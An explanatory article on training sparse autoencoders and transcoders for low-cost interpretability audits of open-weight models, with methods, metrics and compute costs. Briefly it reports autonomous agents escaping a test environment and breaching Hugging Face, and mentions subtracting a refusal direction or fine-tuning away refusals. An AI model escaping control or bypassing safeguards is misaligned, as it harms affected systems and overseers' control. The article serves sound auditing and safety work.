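# Low-cost interpretability tools and the independent auditing of open-weight AI models

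## What can an outsider inspect once a model's weights are public?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's replies, while others publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, run it, and inspect every number it computes while producing a reply.

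Interpretability research tries to make sense of a model's weights. One of its main tools is a learned "dictionary", which splits the model's internal activity into parts that a person can often name. People outside the large laboratories can now train such dictionaries cheaply, which raises the prospect of independent audits of AI models, meaning inspections whose scope, methods and publication the developer does not control.

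### One sentence through a model

To process the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", software first splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the model's vocabulary. Each word here would typically be one token. A table of weights then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in a large model.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that at the last token, "is", the model can use what it has already computed at "capital" and "France". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts, so they are a likely source of the link to Paris. After the last layer, another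 table of weights converts the vector at "is" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A competent model gives "Paris" a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Unlike the weights, they change with the input.

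A layer does not replace the vector it receives but adds to it. Write hₖ for the vector at one token after layer k, and aₖ and mₖ for what that layer's attention and MLP produce. Leaving aside some rescaling, the rule is

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

and after two layers h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂, where h₀ is the vector from the token table. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an inspector can separate the contribution of each part, or add a vector of their own and watch how the prediction changes.

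Some recent models do not add up the outputs of their layers with equal weight. In Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, each layer learns how much weight to give the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Methods that assume equal weights may need changes before they work on Kimi K3.

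### From reply text to weights

How much of this process an inspector can see depends on what the developer hands over. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, arrange the possibilities as a ladder that starts at the reply and climbs down into the model layer by layer. Its main stages, with the weights themselves at the end, are these:

- Reply text. The inspector sends prompts and reads what comes back, as any customer can. This is black-box access.
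- Word probabilities. The inspector also sees how likely the model rated each token. A reply that turns up once in ten thousand runs is hard to catch by sampling, but an inspector who suspects it can multiply the probabilities along that reply and get its likelihood in a single pass.
- Activations. The inspector sees the vectors inside the model, beginning with the last layer and ending with the first.
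- Weights. The inspector can compute everything above, and can also alter activations halfway through a computation, retrain the model, or calculate gradients, which measure how far the output would move if some internal number changed slightly.

White-box access means being able to read, and usually change, a model's weights and internal activations. Access between black-box and white-box is usually called grey-box, though definitions vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies a limited view of activations, and even retraining on the inspector's own data, as grey-box.

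They argue for examining more than a model's reply text because sampling cannot efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs. They add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off). Goyal and colleagues name trade secrets and privacy as reasons for companies to refuse this access. The concern about trade secrets has some basis, since outsiders can work out details of a model's architecture from word probabilities alone.

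### What publication gives and what it withholds

Publishing the weights gives outsiders the most access in that range, without any negotiation. Hardware is still an obstacle, since even at one byte per parameter Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes. But anyone who can run the model can record and alter its activations on any text they choose. For instance, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more likely to refuse requests when they add it and less likely when they subtract it. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

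Outsiders can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) to test what it could do as well as what it does by default. According to Charnock and colleagues, fine-tuning draws out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting misses, and so gives a more reliable upper bound on a model's capabilities. This test matters in practice for open-weight models because any user can fine-tune them too.

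An outsider who runs the model privately can also query it as often as their computing budget allows, without the developer seeing the queries. The downloaded weights don't change, so two groups with the same copy can check each other's results for as long as they keep it. Evaluations of closed models are harder to repeat because developers update and withdraw those models.

Outside investigators of a closed model depend on its developer for access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, there was one external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Nobody can impose such terms on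 a person who has downloaded a model. But downloaded weights would not have helped the investigators learn what the agents did, because weights contain no record of any session.

That is one of many things that publication leaves out. Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public information that evaluators could use into four groups:

- Training data, which would help an inspector anticipate what the model has learned and where to look for trouble.
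- Deployment settings, such as the tools a product gives the model and the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Without the prompt, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a product cannot answer a dangerous question or has orders not to.
- The developer's own evaluations, including results that contradict the published ones.
- Safety measures outside the model, such as filters that screen what goes in and what comes out.

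Developers usually also withhold checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. An inspector who has only the final version cannot see when in training a behaviour appeared. Developers usually withhold "helpful-only" versions too, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An outsider can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning, but the result is a different model from the one the developer holds.

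Developers most consistently leave out the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Moonshot did not disclose Kimi K3's training data or methods at launch. Some developers release more. A Swiss public consortium, for example, published the weights, data and training code of its national model.

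The usual scale of black-, grey- and white-box access does not describe an outsider with public weights well. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, counts training data and checkpoints as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for a business that has the logs and system prompts of a model it deploys but not the weights. The outsider has the weights but not the logs or system prompts, so they can examine the model more closely than that business can but know less about how the model has behaved in use.

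### More concepts than neurons

A model's weights are hard to understand even when all of them are public. In a language model, a typical neuron, which is a single unit inside an MLP, responds to several things that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and proper names. Collecting the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for what they have in common therefore usually doesn't explain what the neuron does. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret. Rotating them and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something.

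The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to compress five features, standing in for concepts, into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were frequently active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

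Features can share dimensions only if they rarely interfere with one another. Suppose five features share two dimensions, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is cos 72°, or about 0.31. If one feature is fully on, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. The network can discard negative and small positive values, leaving only the correct feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are both fully on, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the feature between them, which is off, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network would identify the wrong feature.

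A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A vector with thousands of entries could therefore in principle hold far more concepts than it has entries, with little interference, provided that few are active at once.

It is less certain that large language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what their small networks implied for real ones, and four years later Barez and colleagues still describe superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons can also mix concepts when a network has enough neurons to represent each concept separately. An inspector faces the same practical difficulty in either case, because single neurons are the wrong unit to read.

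A dictionary is a long list of directions, usually many more than the activation vector has entries. Adding up a few of them in the right amounts approximately rebuilds any activation: h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where almost all of the z's are zero. Each direction is a feature, and ideally each feature matches one concept. Instead of several thousand unreadable numbers at the word "is", an inspector would see a short list, perhaps "France", "capital cities" and "a place name comes next". A small network, most often a sparse autoencoder, learns the dictionary from the model's own activations. Nobody has to name the concepts in advance, so the dictionary might include something that no inspector thought to look for. The inspector could then strengthen or remove that feature to test whether it affects behaviour. This method assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions, which Barez and colleagues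 consider a useful approximation with known exceptions.

### Who wants to look inside

Academics mostly want to know how models work. They may ask how a model represents a fact, or what happens inside it when it refuses a request. They need evidence that other researchers can reproduce or refute, and public weights suit this work well because everyone can study the same model.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of a leading developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI, and to examine the company as well as its models. Their definition also requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". So under this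 definition, inspecting public weights cannot be a complete audit, however good the tools, but it could supply evidence for one about the model itself.

Regulators want to know whether a developer has complied with the law and whether a model is dangerous enough to require action. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats the outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who depends on the company for anything beyond inputs and outputs. Once the weights are public, a regulator can inspect the model's internals without relying on the company, but much official testing does not use them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a benchmark on which models try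 to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A benchmark of this kind measures what a model can do, but it does not explain why or ensure that the model is not hiding something.

The value of public weights to all three groups depends partly on whether the models are worth inspecting, and in late 2026 they are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common capability index on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored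 368. Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October, shortly before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. These comparisons cover only publicly available models, and the laboratories may have stronger ones in private.

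Outsiders can download and study, without asking permission, models that equal or come close to the best publicly available models from earlier in the same year. But they lack the training data, the logs and the developer's own findings, and the reliability of their tools is disputed. Are cheap tools and public weights enough for an independent audit under those conditions?

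## How is a dictionary trained on an open-weight model?

Training a dictionary requires the model's weights, a large supply of unlabeled text and a graphics processor. An outsider runs the model on the text, records its activations, trains a sparse autoencoder on them, and then works out what the resulting features mean.

Much of this research uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on it. This section uses those sizes as its example.

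### Recording the activations

A standard dictionary covers one place in the network, so the inspector has to choose a layer. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. They expected a late layer to contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. Work on Gemma-2-2B mostly uses layer 12, near the middle. An inspector can also read a layer's attention or MLP output. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of dictionaries released by Google, covers all three sites in every layer of five Gemma 3 models.

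The choice of text matters too, because a behaviour that the text never triggers leaves no activations to learn from. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. McDougall and colleagues worked at Google, so they could use text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training data, which outsiders usually can't access. For the chat versions, they took users' prompts from public datasets and had the models generate replies.

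The next step is harvesting, which means running the text through the model and saving the vector at each token. At two bytes per number, 500 million vectors from Gemma-2-2B would fill 2.3 terabytes. Karvonen and colleagues avoided storing them all by keeping a buffer of 250,000 vectors, drawing random batches from it and refilling it whenever it was half empty.

Activation vectors from different layers can differ in length by orders of magnitude, so training settings that suit one layer may fail on another. Researchers therefore multiply all the vectors from a layer by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length is 1. After training, they fold the constant into the dictionary's weights so that the dictionary works on raw activations.

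### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature values f(x), and the decoder turns that list into a reconstruction x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying it by x and adding the bias b_enc gives one number per feature, and the function σ sets most of those numbers to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, sums the results and adds a second bias, b_dec.

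With 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 features, each matrix has about 37.7 million entries. The two matrices and the biases together have about 75.5 million parameters, a few per cent of the number in Gemma-2-2B.

Training adjusts these parameters to reduce a loss, which in its general form is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a penalty that grows with the number or size of the active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

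A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the activation is (3, 4). The first two directions rebuild it exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1). The third rebuilds it alone, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both solutions have zero error, so they differ only in their penalty. If S counts active features, the penalties are 2λ and λ. If S adds up their values, the penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so the single feature has the lower penalty either way.

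The encoder has to reach that solution in one step, without trying combinations. Researchers often start training with each encoder row equal to the matching decoder direction. For (3, 4), with the biases at zero, those rows give 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If all three features stayed on, the reconstruction would be (6, 8), twice the input, so σ has to switch off the first two.

### Four ways to switch features off

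The oldest method combines ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, with an L1 penalty, the sum of the feature values. In the example all three numbers are positive, so ReLU alone removes none of them. Training could lower each bias to −4, which would give −1, 0 and 1. ReLU would then keep only the third feature, but its value would be 1 instead of the correct 5. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a general weakness of ReLU, since removing false activations by lowering the bias also makes the real ones too small.

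The L1 penalty also shrinks the real activations. If only the third feature is on, with value z, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the feature settles at 4.5 and the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6). Training could also reduce the penalty by making every feature value smaller and every direction longer to compensate. To prevent this, researchers usually keep each direction at length 1. In *Training SAEs*, a set of practical notes, Stevens recommends rescaling the directions after every step.

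TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, it keeps the 5 in the example unchanged, and the reconstruction is exact. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, and the person training the dictionary directly chooses L0, the average number of active features per token. But every token gets the same number of features, regardless of how much its activation contains.

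BatchTopK relaxes that limit by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so the average is still k per token but individual tokens can have more or fewer. Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active feature and others with more than 80. After training, they replaced the rule with a fixed threshold so that a token's features wouldn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. Recent work such as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method.

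JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so thresholds of 4.5 in the example would leave only the 5. The penalty is the number of active features. This count is hard to train with because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an artificial slope in a narrow window around each threshold to estimate how the average loss over many activations would change with the threshold.

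JumpReLU originally required trial and error to find the λ that produced a desired L0. McDougall and colleagues addressed this with a penalty that grows as the number of active features moves away from a chosen target.

No method is best on every measure. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels tested. But when the reconstructions replaced the original activations in the model, BatchTopK did less damage to the model's predictions than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level.

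### When fewer features are worse

Suppose in the small example (1, 0) stands for "red" and (0, 1) for "triangle", and the model handles colour and shape separately. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then means "red triangle". The loss favours this direction because it uses one feature instead of two, but it hides the model's distinction between colour and shape. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, called feature composition, along with two others that get worse as dictionaries grow.

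In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. A small dictionary might have a feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for full stops, commas and question marks and none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing on some cases it should cover. For a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a new feature for that name fired instead. An inspector who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model was not representing "Lily" as female.

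Matryoshka training reduces these problems by training several dictionaries nested inside one another. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained the first 2,048 features to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions. If the "Lily" feature is outside the smallest group, the general feature has to fire on "Lily" for that group's reconstruction to be accurate.

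Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption using features for a word's first letter. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 with ordinary BatchTopK to 0.05 with nested training. Ordinary training spread each letter over three features on average, while nested training needed one. But nested training explained 70 per cent of the variance rather than 72, and took about 50 per cent longer. That seems worthwhile for an inspector who has to rely on the features' labels being accurate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training still doesn't guarantee that separate runs will find the same features.

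### Finding out what the features mean

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions, some of them useless. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the features in their tests died. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features, by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and adding a loss term that trains dead features to rebuild what the live ones miss. Features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens also tend to be harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues eliminated these with an extra penalty.

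Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand, so researchers use a language model. In automatic labelling, software collects passages that activate a feature, marks the tokens where it fires, and prompts the language model for a short description. To test the description, the software gives the language model new passages in random order, and the language model predicts which ones activate the feature. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used 40 passages to generate each description, spread evenly from the feature's weakest activations to its strongest, and tested each description on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not.

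The scores depend heavily on how the test is built. The SAEBench version uses 14 passages, ten random and four that activate the feature, so always answering "inactive" would score about 71 per cent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured an average of 84 per cent for a Google dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, only about 13 points above that baseline.

Descriptions can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scored well on an earlier test, although it covers many passages where the feature does not fire. A label may also describe what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the model's output. To find this effect, researchers can compare the feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary and list the words it makes more likely. Work reviewed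 in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found labels of this kind more promising for controlling a model's text.

Changing a feature's value in the middle of a computation, known as steering, tests its effect on the output. If feature i has direction dᵢ and value fᵢ(x), setting the value to c changes the activation to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

In the small example, raising the third feature from 5 to 10 moves the activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8). The formula does not change the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to rebuild, so that failure does not distort the result.

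In a similar test in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues copied the values of selected features from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", then checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. A successful edit shows that the features affect the answer, but not that the inspector has found every feature involved, because changing a few can alter behaviour even when a concept is spread over many. Setting features to zero is a stricter test, since the concept's influence disappears completely only if the inspector has found them all.

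### Transcoders and the tracing of computations

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but an auditor may want to know how one state led to another. Suppose there is a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. An experiment on one sentence can show that the surname feature helped activate the later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same, because the MLP responds differently to different inputs.

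A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) showed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that, when transcoders replace the MLPs, an earlier feature i directly contributes fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ) to a later feature j at the same token. Here fᵢ(x) is the earlier feature's value, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and eⱼ is the later feature's encoder row. Only fᵢ(x) depends on the text, since dᵢ · eⱼ is a fixed number that anyone can calculate from the weights. If that number is 0.5 and the earlier feature has a value of 4, the contribution is 2. Effects that pass between tokens also depend on attention, which inspectors usually hold fixed when tracing effects.

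An inspector can get an idea of what a feature means from the weights, before running any text. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, would directly activate one transcoder feature. The top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are surname endings, mostly Polish.

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a transcoder uses some of its features to imitate that part. A skip transcoder handles it by adding a term, W_skip x, to the output. On Gemma-2-2B, Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, using 131,072 features with 32 active per token. The language model predicted where features would fire with 79.6 per cent accuracy for the skip transcoder and 75.8 per cent for the SAE. Replacing the MLP with the skip transcoder raised Gemma's prediction loss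 by 0.53 per cent, compared with 1.60 per cent for the SAE. However, W_skip does some of the computation and has no named features, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it to later research.

A model may also build up one concept over several layers, and separate transcoders would then list it several times. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so it can represent the concept once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and drew "attribution graphs", diagrams showing which features contributed to other features and to the predicted word. Outsiders can draw such graphs with the open software package *circuit-tracer*, which also lets them change feature values to test the contributions a graph shows.

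McDougall and colleagues found that, on a test prompt, cross-layer transcoders used fewer features than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on a prediction. However, the number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers in the model, and Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models.

The simpler graph may also be wrong. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, a cross-layer transcoder can write both B and C directly from A. Its outputs would match the model's, but the graph would leave out the step from B to C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose computation is known, and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage it. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. An auditor who wants to know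 how a model reached a decision should therefore test the steps in a graph by intervening on the original model.

### Measuring a dictionary

Nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect measures. McDougall and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which of these measures are reliable.

Explained variance measures how accurately the dictionary rebuilds activations. It compares the squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation x̄:

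explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A score of 70 per cent leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained. The score does not measure how much the missing part affects the model's output, and a small component of an activation can have a large effect.

A lower L0 means the inspector has fewer features to read at each token. Values between 20 and 200 are typical, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise between different uses. But a sparse and accurate dictionary doesn't necessarily have meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could assign a separate feature to every possible activation, which would give it an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction but explain nothing about the model.

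Another test puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. Some researchers report the increase in loss itself. Others report the "loss recovered":

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation replaced by zeros. Zeros raise the loss so much that even a poor dictionary can score well. If the three losses were 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, for example, the score would be 98 per cent. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent, but with the reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Both versions of the measure are also averages over ordinary text, so a dictionary could miss a rare but dangerous behaviour and still score almost the same.

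Sparse probing checks whether the dictionary contains particular concepts. Given labelled examples, such as texts in French and texts in other languages, researchers find the k features whose activity differs most between the groups and train a small classifier, or probe, on those features alone. High accuracy with k = 1 suggests that one feature tracks the concept. The method works only for concepts that are already labelled, so it gives auditors little information about the unexpected ones they hope to find. High accuracy also doesn't establish that the model uses the feature.

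SAEBench combines loss recovered, sparse probing, automatic labelling and absorption with four tests of whether features can be changed or removed separately. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 dictionaries and found that those with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka dictionaries rebuilt activations slightly less well than some others but came first on five of the eight measures. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, their advantage in removing unwanted associations disappeared.

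Chanin, one of the researchers behind SAEBench, later audited six of its tests, including a newer version of sparse probing. Part of the audit used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could construct a perfect dictionary for comparison. One test, spurious correlation removal, checks whether deleting features for one concept (such as gender) stops a classifier from using that concept to predict another (such as profession). The perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on this test. On another test, targeted probe perturbation, real dictionaries scored lower the longer they trained. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests. Bussmann and colleagues had cited both as evidence for nested training, so that part of their case is now weaker, but the absorption results do not depend on these tests.

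The most reliable test in the audit was the newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original's five. It was still poor at distinguishing dictionaries that differed in only one setting. On several other tests, a different design scored best each time the same four designs were retrained from a new random starting point.

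## How much compute does it take?

Making a dictionary takes two large computations. The inspector runs the model on text to collect its activations, then trains the autoencoder on them. A dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 2B can cost less than a dollar. A set of dictionaries from Google that covers every layer of that model and of the larger Gemma 2 9B took more than a fifth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model.

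### Three formulas

The usual unit of compute is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. Three formulas give rough estimates:

harvesting ≈ 2 · N · T operations

training ≈ 12 · d · M · T operations

storage = T · d · b bytes

N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and T is the number of tokens. The activation vector has d entries, the dictionary has M features, and each stored number takes up b bytes.

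The first formula has a factor of 2 because the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network, so N can be much smaller than the model's advertised size. The formula leaves out some of attention's computation on long texts.

The 12 comes from the autoencoder's two matrices, which together have 2 · d · M parameters. Rebuilding an activation takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to improve the dictionary takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter, or 12 · d · M per token.

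Dividing the second formula by the first gives 6 · d · M / N, the ratio of training compute to harvesting compute. For Gemma-2-2B, with 2.6 billion parameters and vectors of 2,304 entries, training a dictionary of 16,384 features takes 9 per cent as much compute as harvesting for it. Above about 188,000 features, training takes more compute than harvesting.

### Six dictionaries for $1.20

According to Karvonen, the first author of SAEBench, training six dictionaries of about 16,000 features on Gemma-2-2B takes about six hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and costs about $1.20. The run uses 200 million tokens.

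Harvesting the activations takes an estimated 2 × 2.6 billion parameters × 200 million tokens, or about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training each dictionary takes another 9 × 10¹⁶, so the six together add about half as much as the harvest. If the dictionaries read a middle layer, the total is lower because the software can skip the later layers. The six dictionaries differ only in sparsity and learn from the same activations. Harvesting separately for each one would more than quadruple the total compute.

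The $1.20 cost is based on an assumed rental price of 20 cents an hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a November median of 48 cents an hour for the RTX 4090, a newer card. Six hours at that price would cost $2.88, before allowing for the newer card's higher speed.

Other researchers have used more text, wider dictionaries or slower software. Chanin's audit of dictionary benchmarks, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) and *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) include training times, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives times for transcoders. None gives a price, so the prices in the last column below are the reported hours multiplied by Sarı's November medians of $1.94 an hour for an A100, $3.92 for an H100 and $4.61 for an H200.

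| What the researchers trained | Reported GPU time | Calculated price |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE on Gemma-2-2B (*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*) | 8.2 A100-hours | $16 |
| One SAE, 1.5 billion tokens (Chanin) | 12 H100-hours | $47 |
| One wide SAE on Qwen3-1.7B (*Teach the Way It Thinks*) | 116 A100-hours | $225 |
| One wide SAE on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (*Teach the Way It Thinks*) | 352 A100-hours | $683 |
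| One transcoder on one layer (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) | 3 H200-hours | $14 |
| Five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) | 140 H200-hours | $645 |

The two wide SAEs used the same text, models of similar size and 64 features for every entry in the activation vector, yet one took three times as many GPU-hours as the other. The formulas count operations, but GPU time also depends on how busy the software keeps the processors. With the same software and hardware, GPU time is nearly proportional to model size. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that 30 dictionaries took 17 hours on two GPUs for Gemma-2-2B and 60 hours for Gemma-2-9B, which is about 3.5 times as large.

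### Covering every layer

Running text through a model once produces activations at every layer, but each layer needs its own dictionary and stored activations. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with three sites to read in each, or 78 in total. Training Karvonen's six dictionaries at every site would produce 468 dictionaries with 35 billion parameters in total, far too many to train at once on a consumer card. An outsider would have to store about 72 terabytes of activations or run the model again for each site. Repeating the $1.20 job 78 times would cost about $94, so an individual can afford narrow dictionaries for every layer of a small model.

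*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's first full release, which has more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. For Gemma 2 9B, Google trained dictionaries of 131,072 features at all 126 sites, using 8 billion tokens. Training one of these dictionaries takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 500 times as many as one of Karvonen's, because it has 8 times as many features, 40 times as many training tokens, and input vectors about 1.6 times as long.

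Eight of Google's TPU v3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training one dictionary takes about 24 hours, and training one for each of the 126 sites takes roughly 25,000 chip-hours. Collecting the vectors was a small part of the work, because running 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B needs only about as many operations as training three of these dictionaries.

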